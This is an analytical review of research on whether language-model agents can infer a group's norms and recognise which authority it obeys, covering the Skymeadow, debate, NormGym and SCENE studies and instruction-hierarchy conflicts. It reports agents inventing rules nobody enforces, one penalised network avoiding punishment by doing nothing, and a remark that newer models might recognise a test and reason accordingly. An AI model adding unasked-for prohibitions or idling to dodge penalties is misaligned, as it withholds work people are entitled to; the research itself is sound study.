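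The Bayesian learner has the same problem if it assumes that the growers never switch institutions. It can avoid this by allowing a small chance, say 1% a day, that they have switched. With only A and B as hypotheses and the likelihoods used above, it would think B about as likely as A after two days of contrary evidence and would be 90% sure of B after three. A learner that allowed for more frequent switches would react faster, but a day of odd behaviour would mislead it more easily.

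### Why pointless rules can be informative

These repairs work only if the newcomer keeps receiving new evidence, and serious breaches may be rare. If nobody has drained the village pond for a year, the newcomer can't tell whether the neighbours would still shun a thief. Silly rules, whose content affects nobody's welfare, give people more frequent chances to find out. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) uses the example of the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend hours a day making and repairing arrows, and on nine foraging trips they carried 402 and used 9. They make the arrows to a set pattern with dark feathers. One man makes much longer arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him for it. His arrows harm nobody, but the mockery shows that the group still notices and punishes rule-breaking.

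Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this. In each encounter, a potential rule-breaker obeys only if a bystander is a punisher, someone who punishes violations. If the rule is important, the potential victim gains 1 when the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. If the rule is silly, the victim gains and loses nothing but still learns whether the bystander is a punisher. Anyone can leave the group, and staying is worthwhile only if more than half its members are punishers. If punishers lose nothing by showing what they are, then as silly encounters come to outnumber important ones, members learn almost everything they need to know before they risk a loss.

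The simulations used groups of 100 in which punishers gave up a small part of their payoff to show that they would punish. In one set, 60% of members were punishers, which made staying worthwhile, but the simulations assumed that a shock had left members as unsure of that figure as if they had seen only two encounters. Meeting one non-punisher would then cut a member's estimate from 60% to 40%, whereas after the equivalent of 50 encounters it would cut the estimate only to 59%. When signalling reduced payoffs only slightly and nine encounters in ten involved silly rules, about three-quarters of these groups survived to the end of the period reported, with an average of 50 members. The surviving groups that had fewer silly rules lost most of their members.

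When the true share of punishers was only 40%, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members because they lost more than they gained by staying. Silly rules therefore helped members respond correctly to both good and bad news. When members were already well informed, the rules were only a burden, and groups with many of them were more likely to shrink or collapse.

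A newcomer could use silly rules in the same way. Suppose chief A tells everyone to wear straw hats on Mondays. Each bare head is a low-stakes test of whether the growers still punish on A's word, and it happens far more often than a theft. But in the model, punishers punish every breach, silly or serious. Real villagers might enjoy mocking a bare head and still do nothing when a powerful neighbour drains the pond. And the hats are evidence about A only if the growers learned the rule from him and not from their grandparents.

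Silly rules may also help agents learn to punish and obey. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, trained agents to forage where one kind of berry was poisonous but slow to do harm. The agents learned to avoid it better when eating it was taboo and other agents punished those who ate it. In the middle stages of training, adding a taboo on a harmless berry improved the group's returns further, because the agents learned to enforce and obey taboos faster and more reliably. The designers had specified which berries were forbidden, as Vinitsky and colleagues point out, so the agents learned to enforce a rule but did not have to discover who sets it.

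### What finding out should cost

A newcomer can learn faster by taking risks. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan describe two ways of acting on an uncertain belief. An agent can obey a rule only once the rule's probability passes a threshold, or it can pick a set of rules at random, weighted by its current beliefs, follow that set for a while, and then pick again. Suppose the newcomer is 85% sure that the growers follow A. With a threshold of 95%, it would not yet obey A. If it picked at random instead, it would obey A about 85% of the time and test the alternatives the rest of the time, learning from the tests but getting scolded for some of them.

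The formal definition of normative competence can be used to judge whether such risks are worth taking. It treats the group's classification of acts, its way of punishing them and its members' usual behaviour as unknown. The agent holds and updates beliefs about all three, and its reward includes both material payoffs and expected sanctions. This is a Bayes-adaptive planning problem, because the agent considers how each action will change what it knows as well as what it earns. An agent is ε-competent if its average reward across the groups it might join is within ε of what it would have earned had it known all three from the start.

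Suppose half of all villages follow A, who says apples, and half follow B, who says bananas. A newcomer that can't watch or ask first does best by trying bananas. It loses nothing in a B village, while in an A village it gets 7 instead of 10 and then knows whom to follow. The average loss is 1.5, so no method of inference could make ε smaller than that. Asking a neighbour would be worthwhile if it reduced the newcomer's payoff by less than 1.5. If nine villages in ten follow A, the newcomer should start with apples, and the unavoidable loss falls to 0.7, a tenth of the 7 it would lose in a B village.

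The definition sets a standard but doesn't supply a method, and exact Bayes-adaptive planning is usually impractical except in small problems. Because the definition uses an average, an agent can also score well without learning anything. If 99 villages in 100 follow A, an agent that picks apples every day, even after a scolding, loses 7 a day in the remaining village. Over a ten-day stay, its average loss across all 100 villages is only 0.7, which matches the best possible newcomer in the previous example. To detect such an agent, a test has to make each chief the authoritative one equally often.

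## Did language-model agents find the authoritative institution when tested?

Sarkar and colleagues tested their normative module in a simulated village. A newcomer with the module usually ended up picking the crop the villagers wanted, and a newcomer without it often didn't. This appears to be the first direct test of whether a language-model agent can tell which institution a group obeys. But in this village, an agent could have earned the same score by copying its neighbours without listening to a chief.

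### The village of Skymeadow

The environment, Normative Orchards, contains a village named Skymeadow where villagers can harvest apples, bananas, peaches, oranges or plums. At the start of each step, one or more chieftains announce which crop everyone should harvest. The villagers then talk, and each harvests a crop.

The newcomer runs on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. On arrival, its only instruction is to "be a good citizen", and it learns that the community does better if everyone harvests the same crop. The background agents follow fixed policies that the researchers wrote, and can sanction others only by criticising them verbally. In one example, a villager scolds another for "continued disobedience of Chieftain Ophilia's guidance".

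The module gives more weight to chieftains whose verdicts match the villagers' criticism. Sarkar and colleagues compared a newcomer that had the module with a baseline newcomer that lacked it. They ran each setting three times and scored the harvests once the newcomer's behaviour had settled, which took four to eight steps.

### A chieftain whom nobody obeys

In one experiment, Skymeadow had a single chieftain, who told everyone to pick apples. The background agents all picked the same other crop and criticised anyone who followed the chieftain, so the right response was to ignore the announcement.

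With five background agents, the newcomer with the module almost never picked apples. With only one background agent, it picked them by mistake, more often when there were more crops to choose from. The baseline newcomer kept picking a high proportion of apples even when nobody else did and its neighbours criticised it for doing so.

Sarkar and colleagues defend the mistake in the smallest village as reasonable, because the whole community then consists of the newcomer, the chieftain and one other person. A Bayesian newcomer might make the same mistake with so little evidence. Suppose it arrives 90% sure that the chieftain is in charge, and expects a villager to defy the chieftain 20% of the time if that is true and 90% of the time if it is not. After meeting one defiant villager, it is still 67% sure that the chieftain is in charge. After meeting five who made up their minds independently,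 it is only about 0.5% sure.

This defence weakens as the criticism continues. The chieftain only makes announcements, so in the smallest village all the criticism comes from the one neighbour. A newcomer that wanted to avoid criticism would soon have reason to give up apples, whoever it thought was in charge.

### One chieftain among several

The other experiment comes closer to the problem of chiefs A and B. Skymeadow had several chieftains, and the background agents all followed the same one's announcements when harvesting and criticising. That chieftain called for apples, so apples were now the right choice.

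Apples made up at least 90% of the picks by the newcomer with the module in every setting, however many chieftains and background agents there were. If the chieftains all named different crops, a newcomer that followed one at random would average 50% apples with two chieftains and 20% with five. Sarkar and colleagues give no percentage for the baseline in their text, but they write that it frequently failed to settle on apples, especially when there were few villagers to criticise it.

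Apples were the wrong choice in one experiment and the right choice in the other, so a preference for apples can't explain why the module helped in both. The baseline tended to obey a lone chieftain even though the village didn't, and it often failed to settle on the right chieftain when there were several. This may be because GPT-4 was inclined to obey whoever made an official-sounding announcement, which doesn't help when several people make them.

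The instruction to be a good citizen could have encouraged this, since a good citizen might well harvest what the chieftain calls important for the community's prosperity and put up with some grumbling. If so, the baseline's persistence with apples may reflect how GPT-4 understood its instruction more than a failure to notice what the villagers were doing. Telling the baseline which chieftain the villagers followed, if any, would help to separate the two explanations. If it still picked the wrong crop, it would be failing to act on what it had been told.

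### What the newcomer heard

Sarkar and colleagues published a log of eight half-hour steps in a village of four. At every step, the chieftain, Ophilia, makes the same announcement, which begins "Valued citizens of Skymeadow, let's focus on harvesting apples". The log is written from the point of view of a villager named Alice, who is presumably the newcomer. At the second step she answers, "Let's not neglect other fruits like bananas, just because of Chieftain Ophilia's orders." The others repeat her reply almost word for word for most of the morning, and 30 of the 32 harvests are bananas.

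The criticism in this log has little to do with what anyone does. Before the log records a single harvest, Alice complains that many villagers are rushing to harvest apples. All four then pick bananas, and half an hour later she makes the same complaint. When a villager named Anthony finally picks apples, twice in a row, the others keep repeating their usual lines and nobody criticises him in particular. A newcomer could gather from this talk that the village disapproves of following Ophilia, but it could not practise linking a sanction to the act that caused it, a skill central to normative competence. Anthony's choice of apples is also odd if he is a background agent with a fixed policy of ignoring the chieftain.

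The villagers also appeal to a different authority, the elders, who they say taught them to value diversity in the harvest. Nearly all of them then pick the same fruit. The published description of the environment mentions chieftains but no elders, so the language model may have invented the elders to justify disobeying Ophilia.

Alice shows no sign of learning in the log, since she opposes the apple harvest from her first remark and picks bananas at every step. According to the caption, the agent follows the correct authoritative institution, but Ophilia is the only chieftain who speaks and the villagers mostly defy her. The log therefore fits the experiment with the ignored chieftain much better than it fits its caption.

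### Copying the neighbours would have worked

A newcomer could get a perfect score in both experiments without identifying any institution, by ignoring every announcement and picking whatever most of its neighbours picked at the previous step. With the ignored chieftain, it would pick the villagers' crop from the second step onwards. With several chieftains, it would see the villagers picking apples and do the same. In both cases, it would be making the correct choice by the time the researchers scored the harvests.

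Copying works this well only if the obeyed chieftain keeps naming the same crop, and he apparently did. Ophilia's eight announcements in the log are identical. In the experiment with several chieftains, Sarkar and colleagues describe the obeyed one as calling for apples and use the share of apples as the score, which would make little sense if he had also called for plums. They suggest imagining a village that benefits from rotating its crops, but they report no run in which the obeyed chieftain changed the crop he called for.

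The baseline newcomer could also see its neighbours but often picked something else, so GPT-4 did not copy automatically and the module had some effect. The module may have worked by prompting GPT-4 to predict, before each harvest, whether the villagers would criticise its intended crop. Prompting GPT-4 to predict its partner's move had already helped it in Akata and colleagues' Battle of the Sexes, which had no institution. The module's questions about the villagers could have produced a similar improvement without its questions about the chieftains.

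It would help to test a version of the module that keeps the question about the villagers but drops the chieftains and their weights. If the newcomer still picked 90% apples, the part of the module that identifies institutions would not be responsible for the result. Sarkar and colleagues compare the full module only with no module. They also report what the newcomer harvested but not the weights it learned for each chieftain, which would be more direct evidence that it had found the right one.

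The number of villagers doesn't separate the explanations either, because a larger village has both more critics and more people to copy. An experiment could tell them apart by keeping five neighbours in the village and varying how many of them criticise. An agent that learns from sanctions should do worse when four of the five stop criticising, whereas an agent that copies its neighbours should do just as well.

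Later studies give mixed evidence on whether unenforced habits are copied. Wynn and colleagues found that newcomers copied them. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook such a habit for the rule in communities whose rules it had already mastered.

### Have the chieftain change crops

A better test would have the obeyed chieftain switch crops without warning. An agent that tracks the chieftain would switch the same morning. An agent that copies others would choose yesterday's crop and switch a day later. An agent that had learned from criticism that the village punishes everything except apples would also switch late.

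Recognising an institution helps most when the rule changes. A newcomer that only copies can get by while the rule stays the same, but it picks the wrong crop every time it changes.

The chief whom the growers ignore also has to switch crops. Otherwise, an agent could pass the test by following whichever chief names a new crop. Suppose the growers follow chief A, and yesterday A named apples while B named bananas. The table shows which crop each kind of newcomer would pick today.

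| Today's announcements | Follows A | Copies yesterday's harvest | Follows B | Follows whichever chief changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A apples, B bananas | apples | apples | bananas | no guidance |
| A plums, B bananas | plums | apples | bananas | plums |
| A apples, B peaches | apples | apples | peaches | peaches |
| A plums, B peaches | plums | apples | peaches | plums or peaches |

No single row separates the agent that follows A from all the others. In the second row, the copier behaves differently from the agent that follows A, but the agent that chases novelty does not. In the third row, the agent that chases novelty behaves differently, but the copier does not.

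In Skymeadow the villagers talk between the announcement and the harvest, so a newcomer could learn from the conversation which crop the others were about to choose and immediately copy them. To rule this out, the newcomer would have to commit to a crop before anyone else spoke.

The scoring would also need to change. If A switched once in eight days, a copier that started on the right crop would be wrong on only one day and score 88%, just short of the 90% that Sarkar and colleagues report for the module. Scoring only the days after a switch would avoid this. So would having A draw one of the five crops at random each morning, because a copier would then match A only 20% of the time. Random draws are also better than a regular rotation, which an agent could learn without listening to anybody.

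One village isn't enough to rule out luck, however many times A switches. An agent that chose between the two chiefs by coin toss on arrival and then stuck with its choice would have a perfect record in half of all villages. It would choose correctly in all of five villages only about 3% of the time, so a perfect record across a handful of new villages would be unlikely to come from luck.

Switching the fruit that the chieftain, Ophilia, calls for would also clarify the experiment in which she is ignored. Sarkar and colleagues say that the background agents chose fruit contrary to her suggestions, but as long as she calls for apples every day, nobody can tell whether the villagers are indifferent or defiant. If she called for bananas one morning, indifferent villagers would go on picking bananas, while defiant ones would switch to another fruit. If the villagers are defiant, her announcements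 still influence the harvest, and a newcomer would need to listen to them to know which fruit to avoid.

In the simplest version of the test, the growers obey A's new announcement at once, which is easy to arrange when the researchers write the growers' policies. Real groups are slower, and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay allows for a period of adjustment after a legal change. If two of five growers kept enforcing the old rule for another day, they would scold a newcomer that correctly followed A. Harvests alone would then not reliably show whether the newcomer had understood the village, so the researchers would also need to look at its predictions.

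### What Skymeadow leaves out

The game has no payoffs. Sarkar and colleagues tell the agents that the community benefits when everyone picks the same crop, but the simulation does not include any such benefit. An individual villager also gains nothing by picking a different crop, so Skymeadow is not a cooperation dilemma in the paper's own sense. The newcomer has to find out what the villagers want, but complying requires no sacrifice.

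The lack of payoffs also undercuts the paper's claims about welfare. According to its abstract, agents that coordinate their sanctions raise average welfare. The experiments measure only the newcomer's harvests. These may be a fair sign of coordination, but they can't show that anyone is better off or that the newcomer criticises the right people, so the claim about coordinated sanctions rests on the theory.

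Agents lose nothing by criticising in Skymeadow, and the background agents criticise because their policies require it. The experiments therefore can't address Hadfield and Weingast's question of why anyone would punish others when doing so leaves the punisher worse off. Because their policies are fixed, the villagers never change their minds or tire of enforcing the rule, and the newcomer can't persuade them of anything. The right answer stays the same while the newcomer looks for it, which allows a clean test of recognition but makes the task easier than joining a real group.

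With only three runs per setting, a newcomer that settles on the right crop every time could still have quite a low true success rate. An agent that succeeds only 37% of the time would succeed in all three runs about one time in twenty. Repeated harvests within a run add little evidence once the newcomer has settled into a habit. The module's record is more convincing than this calculation suggests because it held in every setting with several chieftains, but the exact figure of 90% is less reliable than the direction of the result.

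Sarkar and colleagues also conclude that the module helps agents identify the authoritative institution faster, but their results compare behaviour only after it has settled. To support a claim about speed, they would need to report how many steps each newcomer took to reach the right crop, or how many scoldings it received on the way.

### No replication with newer models

All of this evidence comes from one model, which is now more than three years old. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments with a model from 2025 or 2026. The baseline's failures are the findings most likely to be out of date, because a newer model might consider what the villagers would criticise even without a module prompting it to. It might also recognise a village with rival chieftains as a test and reason accordingly.

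The closest recent studies test whether an agent can learn a group's rule, not whether it can identify the authoritative institution. Li and colleagues put current models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, into simulated communities with scripted members and a hidden rule. *SCENE* (2026) does much the same in group chats, where the newcomer has to infer the rule from how other participants behave and react to its mistakes. Neither study describes an institution that announces the rule, and in Li and colleagues' communities the rule stays fixed while the newcomer learns it. An agent could therefore do well in those communities and still be unable to tell which of two chiefs has authority.

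Wynn and colleagues believe their study was the first to evaluate normative competence in language models, and Li and colleagues call theirs the first testbed for it in interactive agents. Sarkar and colleagues had already used the term and tested part of the ability in 2024, so both claims are true only if they refer to learning an unannounced rule. The two experiments in Skymeadow still seem to be the only direct evidence about choosing between institutions.

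## How well do current language models infer rules from sanctions?

A newcomer can find out which chief the growers obey only if it can tell what they scold people for. Three studies from 2026 test whether models can do this in groups where no chief or other institution announces the rules. A model that can't would probably also struggle to tell which of two chiefs a group obeys.

### Debaters who stop answering

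Wynn and colleagues placed a newcomer in a group that debates hard multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU-Pro. The newcomer runs on Gemma 3 4B, a small model, and the two background agents run on GPT-5-nano. Each agent writes an answer with its reasoning, reads what the others wrote, and revises its answer over three rounds.

The background agents share a rule, such as putting a check mark in every message. If the newcomer's last message broke the rule, they reply "No response." instead of sharing their reasoning. The newcomer answers more questions correctly when it can read their reasoning, so it benefits from finding the rule.

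Most of the 48 rules concern format or wording, such as ending with a farewell, staying under 30 words, or using the word "true" exactly twice. Ten involve invented words, such as writing "plok" instead of "therefore". Wynn and colleagues chose these silly rules because they are unlikely to appear in a model's training data.

The newcomer can infer from a refusal that something was wrong with its message, but not what. A 150-word message has many features that could have caused the refusal, so the newcomer can learn more by watching the others. Over 50 questions, it goes from mostly observing to always taking part.

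The simplest newcomer had a record of its last ten debates in its prompt and no separate component for finding rules. It rarely followed the rule, even when it ran on a Claude Sonnet model, and its accuracy on the exam questions stayed below 30%. Wynn and colleagues conclude that agents need an explicit normative module.

The comparison doesn't quite support that conclusion, because the prompts also differ in how much they reveal. The memory-only newcomer's prompt never mentions a rule. It instructs the newcomer to "find constructive ways to re-establish dialogue" if the others avoid discussion, which sounds like a request to be more polite. The modules' prompts include instructions to match a pattern or look for a hidden rule. A fairer baseline would add one sentence to the memory-only prompt, stating that the group refuses to talk to anyone who breaks an unstated rule.

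### Four normative modules

Wynn and colleagues built four modules that each edit the newcomer's message before the others see it. A module can run on a different model from the newcomer's.

| Module | Evidence | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Transcripts of the background agents' debates | Rewrites the message to match the patterns in the transcripts, without stating a rule |
| Infer + Edit | The same kind of transcripts | Writes the rule down in a sentence or two, then edits the message to fit |
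| Contrastive | Those transcripts, plus messages from the newcomer that met with refusals | Looks for what separates the two sets, states a rule, then edits |
| Theory of Mind | Messages from the background agents and the newcomer | Estimates what each background agent believes the rule to be, revises its own guess, then edits |

Direct Edit, which never states a rule, did best, with messages that satisfied the rule about 61% of the time on average. Infer + Edit's results depended heavily on the model, reaching 63% with Gemma 4 31B but only 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. Wynn and colleagues attribute this to errors in the written rule, which carry over into every edit.

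Deeper reasoning about the other agents' minds made little difference. In a smaller test with six rules and Qwen3 8B, agents using the Theory of Mind module followed the rule 20.0% of the time. Adding estimates of what the background agents thought about the newcomer raised this to 21.1%, a negligible gain given only one run per rule. The module also receives the background agents' messages without speaker labels, which makes it hard to tell what any one of them believes.

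How often the modules followed a rule depended heavily on its type. They most often followed rules that required one small addition, such as a symbol or a fixed phrase, doing so 61% of the time. They followed rules that set a minimum number of uses for a word 42% of the time, rules that required replacing a word throughout the message 30% of the time, and rules that required an exact count only 17% of the time.

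Exact counts are hard for a language model to produce even when it has identified the rule, so these rates depend on both finding the rule and carrying it out. Some differences in the rates seem unrelated to inference. When the rule required messages to open with a particular word, Direct Edit with Qwen3 8B complied 62% of the time for "gramblix" but only 1.6% of the time for "zorbax". The Contrastive module's editing prompt also asks for plain text with no special characters, which conflicts with any rule that requires an emoji and may explain some of the module's scores of exactly zero.

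The figures for single rules also need some caution, because the rate for the check mark is 79% in the paper's prose but 55% in its table. The ranking of rule types is therefore safer to rely on than the exact percentages.

### Copying habits that nobody enforces

In a second experiment, the background agents also had personal habits. One might put a star in all its messages while another kept using the word "side", but neither refused to talk to agents who didn't share its habit. Copying these habits would be what psychologists call over-imitation, the copying of needless actions.

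The newcomers often copied these habits. Many models copied them more often than they followed the rule, and the models that followed the rule most often also copied the most. In one run, the Theory of Mind module correctly inferred that messages needed a lightning bolt, but wrongly inferred that they also needed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

The newcomer had the evidence to avoid this mistake. If Ruth whistles while she picks apples and nobody scolds Tom for never whistling, whistling can't be compulsory. In the debates, each habit likewise belonged to one agent, and the group kept talking to the agent without it.

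The Direct Edit prompt tells the model to match the transcripts, so copying the star follows the instructions and doesn't require using this evidence. The other prompts ask for a rule, and the Contrastive prompt asks for the minimal one. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules still copied, though somewhat less than Infer + Edit. In one case where the rule required a star, the Contrastive module inferred that every message must contain "velmish".

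Wynn and colleagues then gave the newcomer a reason to copy selectively. They limited it to 200 words, told both the newcomer and the module about the limit, and gave the background agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or listing twelve numbered steps. A sonnet of fourteen eight-word lines uses up 112 words, which leaves 88 for the reasoning, the answer and the real rule, so a selective newcomer would drop the sonnet.

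Accuracy and rule-following both fell steeply with nearly every module and model. Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model in the modules, lost more than half of its score on both. Wynn and colleagues contrast this with a 2016 experiment in which preschool children copied fewer needless actions when copying meant a material loss.

They infer that the newcomers kept copying, because the drop was largest for the modules and models that had copied most before. This is plausible, but the sonnets also make the transcripts much longer. A newcomer could do worse because the check mark is harder to spot among fourteen lines of verse, even if it writes no verse itself. Giving newcomers the same transcripts without the word limit would help separate the two explanations.

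### A café with a hidden rule

In Li and colleagues' NormGym environment, the newcomer moves around a grid that represents a café. It has to reach a place such as the counter or a chair and then leave, while five to nine scripted background agents do the same. A hidden rule forbids some moves, but agents can still make them. Any agent that breaks the rule is marked for one step with a red cross that everyone can see.

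Li and colleagues wrote 50 arbitrary rules in four families:

- 12 access rules limit where an agent may go, for example by closing one of the doors.
- 11 procedure rules limit how or when it may move, for example only on even-numbered turns.
- 16 coordination rules set the shape of the queue at the counter.
- 11 allocation rules share out seats, doors and areas, sometimes by the colour of an agent's shirt.

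The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the rule. At each step it moves and writes down its current best guess. One background agent ignores the rule so the newcomer can observe some violations. Afterwards, the newcomer keeps its final guess and plays six new episodes, three in the café and three in a different setting such as a bank or library. The shortest route to the goals always breaks the rule, so an agent can't comply just by taking the direct path.

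The main score, joint success, is the share of test episodes in which the newcomer reached both goals without any violations. The table gives the percentages for the café.

| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
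| GPT-5.6 Sol with the rule in its prompt | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |
| Best human on each rule | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 |

Four smaller open-weight models scored between 0% and 3.3%. The leading models scored only slightly lower in unfamiliar settings, where Claude Opus 5 reached 51.3%.

GPT-5.6 Sol's two rows are the most useful comparison. Its score more than doubled when it didn't have to discover the rule, so most of its failures came from not knowing the rule. The debate experiment's rates can't be split into failures from not knowing the rule and other failures.

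Li and colleagues included people to check that the rules were learnable, and the human figure is good evidence that they were. It doesn't show that a typical person would beat Claude Opus 5, because it counts only the best attempt at each rule. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 rules, which makes about four attempts per rule. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed about 87% of the time.

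The models in the table are also no longer the newest. Li and colleagues did not test Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon, and Wynn and colleagues mostly ran their modules on much smaller models. Either set of scores could be quite different with a current model.

### Whose punishment does the newcomer learn from?

Li and colleagues tracked how each model's guess changed over the 200 steps, using GPT-5.6 Sol to grade the guesses against the true rule. Human raters mostly agreed with a sample of its grades. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly during the first 50 steps but little after that, although the models kept breaking the rule and receiving red crosses.

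The newcomer's guesses about the rules improved most after its own violations, less after it saw another agent's violation, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. People who took the test said they had relied mainly on watching others, or on both watching others and their own experience.

From step 40 to step 96 of one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol's inferred rule was that nobody may move within six squares of an agent from a different group. During that time, other agents made 173 moves that would have broken this supposed rule, about three per step, and none received a red cross. Sol changed its inferred rule only when its own move brought a penalty.

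Part of this asymmetry may come from the experiment's design. According to the published prompts, the newcomer's memory records its own penalties, including up to five that are more than ten steps old. Another agent's penalty appears only as a red cross in the current image, and is gone one step later unless the model mentioned it in its reasoning. A person with the same memory might also learn more from their own mistakes than from other people's.

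Even an ideal learner could show some asymmetry. An agent normally makes moves it believes are allowed, so a penalty for one of them shows that its belief is wrong. A penalty for another agent may fit what the agent already believes, leaving it nothing to revise. A single compliant move is also usually weak evidence, because the agent might have made it even if there were no rule.

Neither point explains the 173 moves, because each one contradicted Sol's belief, and Sol saw new examples at nearly every step, so it didn't need to remember earlier ones. This episode is harder to explain away than the averages, although it is only one example, which Li and colleagues selected as representative.

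*SCENE*, the study of group chats, reports slightly more favourable results for the strongest models. The chats have hidden rules, such as answering bad news with dark humour. Claude Opus 4.7 apologised, backed down or changed its tone soon after 84% of the objections to its breaches, and Gemini 3.1 Pro after 80%. Four open-weight models ranged from 58% to 72%. Across the models, direct complaints worked 80% of the time and mocking imitation only 61%, so a model joining a group might miss some of the ridicule that real villages rely on.

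An agent can notice an objection and apologise without working out the rule. *SCENE* also measured whether agents learned from watching. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to commit fewer breaches after their first one if they had seen more examples of correct behaviour before it. The rank correlations were modest, at −0.33 and −0.24, and those for the open-weight models were close to zero.

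This pattern could also arise because a rule happens to suit a model's usual manners. The model would then break the rule late and seldom, so it would see many examples before its first breach and commit few breaches afterwards. All six models did much better when the group's rule was to be informal than when it was to be formal, which shows how strong such habits are. The automated judge that did the scoring, Gemini 3 Flash, also belongs to the same family as one of the models under test. *SCENE* is therefore weak evidence that the best models learn from others' good behaviour, and it doesn't outweigh the finding from the café.

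### Do the two studies disagree about copying?

Li and colleagues also tested whether a newcomer would confuse a habit with a rule, and their result seems to contradict that of Wynn and colleagues. For eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly in every test, they gave all the background agents an extra habit that nobody enforced. The agents all left by the same door if the rule was about how to move, and paused after each step if it was about access or allocation.

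Sol kept its perfect score on six of the eight rules. It did worse on the other two, both of which closed one of the doors. In one case, it attributed the pauses to rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the rule about the door. Li and colleagues conclude that simple imitation doesn't generally explain Sol's success.

However, the two studies measure different things. Wynn and colleagues count a debater as over-imitating if it adds a needless star. In the café, an agent that copied the pauses would still score perfectly if it reached both goals within 100 steps. By that standard, the debater that used the lightning bolt, the star, "side" and "velmish" would also have succeeded, because it met the only requirement the group enforced. Sol never named the planted habit as the rule, which is better evidence in its favour than its score.

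Li and colleagues found that models believed many invented rules at the end of the ordinary learning phase. They had GPT-5.6 Sol split each final belief into separate rules and classify them. For Claude Opus 5, the best performer, 43% of the rules were spurious, meaning that the true rule neither stated nor implied them. After one set of 200 steps, with no habit planted to mislead it, Opus 5 had correctly worked out how the queue bends to the left. But it had also decided that agents must leave by a particular route and keep out of certain areas.

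The choice of rules also favoured Sol, since it had already mastered all eight and none came from the coordination family, its weakest. An agent that has found a rule explaining every red cross has little reason to look for another, whereas one that is still unsure might well settle on the pauses as the explanation.

Sol is much stronger than the models that ran the debate modules, but that alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the models in the debate study that followed the rule best copied more than the others. The form of the sanction may matter at least as much. A red cross appears straight after a single move, so the newcomer knows almost exactly what caused it. A refusal to answer applies to a whole message, so its cause is less clear, and copying everything in an acceptable message is an easy way to avoid being refused.

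The results are therefore compatible. A strong model that has mastered a rule can usually ignore an irrelevant habit when the sanctions are precise. A model tends to add requirements that don't exist when the sanctions are vaguer or it only partly understands the rule. Running GPT-5.6 Sol in the debates, or counting how often it copied the pauses in the café, would test this reading directly.

### Can training help?

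Li and colleagues tried to teach the missing skill to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They trained it on 33 of the 50 rules and tested it on the other 17, with separate training for each family. They trained one version to pick the true rule from a list, another to choose permitted moves, a third to judge whether another agent's move broke the rule, and a fourth to both choose and judge moves.

The test covered 17 new rules with three café episodes each, for 51 episodes in all. The original model never succeeded. The version that practised both skills succeeded in seven episodes (13.7%), and the others scored between 0% and 3.9%. The improvement is real but small, and it comes from a single training run.

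Training raised the model's accuracy at judging other agents' moves from 53%, barely better than guessing, to 84% in the combined version. Back in the café, though, the trained models still hardly changed their beliefs when they saw other agents comply or receive red crosses. They could judge another agent's behaviour when asked, but they didn't use that ability to find the rule. Li and colleagues trained only a model with four billion parameters, so a larger one might transfer the skill better.

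### What it costs to learn only from one's own mistakes

In human groups, people learn what is acceptable from the sanctions they see or hear about through gossip, as well as from those they receive. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats this as one of the main functions of punishment. An agent that responds mainly to its own punishments gets little of this benefit.

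Suppose a newcomer and nine other people in the village break rules equally often, each scolding lowers the offender's payoff by 5, and ten scoldings are enough to work out the rule. A newcomer that learned from everyone's scoldings would on average receive one of the ten and lose 5, while one that learned only from its own would have to receive all ten and lose 50. In the café, a violation takes away 20 points, as much as the newcomer earns by reaching both goals.

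Penalties can also discourage an agent from doing anything. Li and colleagues trained simple neural networks, not language models, by trial and error for a million steps on each rule. Without penalties, one type of network completed every task in the café. With penalties, its task score fell to 10.7%, and in about a fifth of the test episodes it did nothing but wait, which let it avoid punishment without learning the rule.

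Invented prohibitions are especially hard for such an agent to correct. If a newcomer wrongly believes that the growers forbid walking through the orchard at noon, it will stay out and never learn from its own experience that the path was open. It could learn this by watching other people walk through unpunished, but Sol ignored this kind of evidence 173 times.

The same weakness would matter in a village with two chiefs. If chief A named a new crop and all five growers chose it, nobody would be scolded. A newcomer that learned only from its own punishments would miss this evidence that the growers obey chief A.

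## What do language models take as signs of authority and legitimacy?

An agent that learns little from watching other people's punishments needs another way to choose between two chiefs. It could go by form, meaning a chief's title, his official tone or, for a language model, where his words appear in its prompt. It could go by social evidence, meaning whom the growers obey and what they punish. Or it could go by procedure, meaning whether a chief was elected, listens to complaints, applies his rules consistently and keeps to matters that are his to decide.

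Social evidence bears most directly on which chief is authoritative, and procedure on whether he is legitimate. Form, such as a title, is useful only if it goes along with one of these. If 95% of real chiefs and 80% of pretenders use a title, hearing it multiplies the odds that a man is the real chief by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. By comparison, a single scolding that fitted chief A's announcement multiplied the odds of A over B by nine in the earlier Bayesian example.

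### Rank, titles and majorities

Developers already give language models an official hierarchy based on which message an instruction appears in. A developer's standing instructions go into a "system message" ahead of the conversation, and the model is supposed to follow them when the user's request conflicts with them. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 on 1,200 such conflicts. For example, the system message might demand at least ten sentences while the user demanded fewer than five. The models followed 75% to 91% of these instructions when given only one at a time, but in a conflict they followed the system message between 9.6% and 45.8% of the time, depending on the model.

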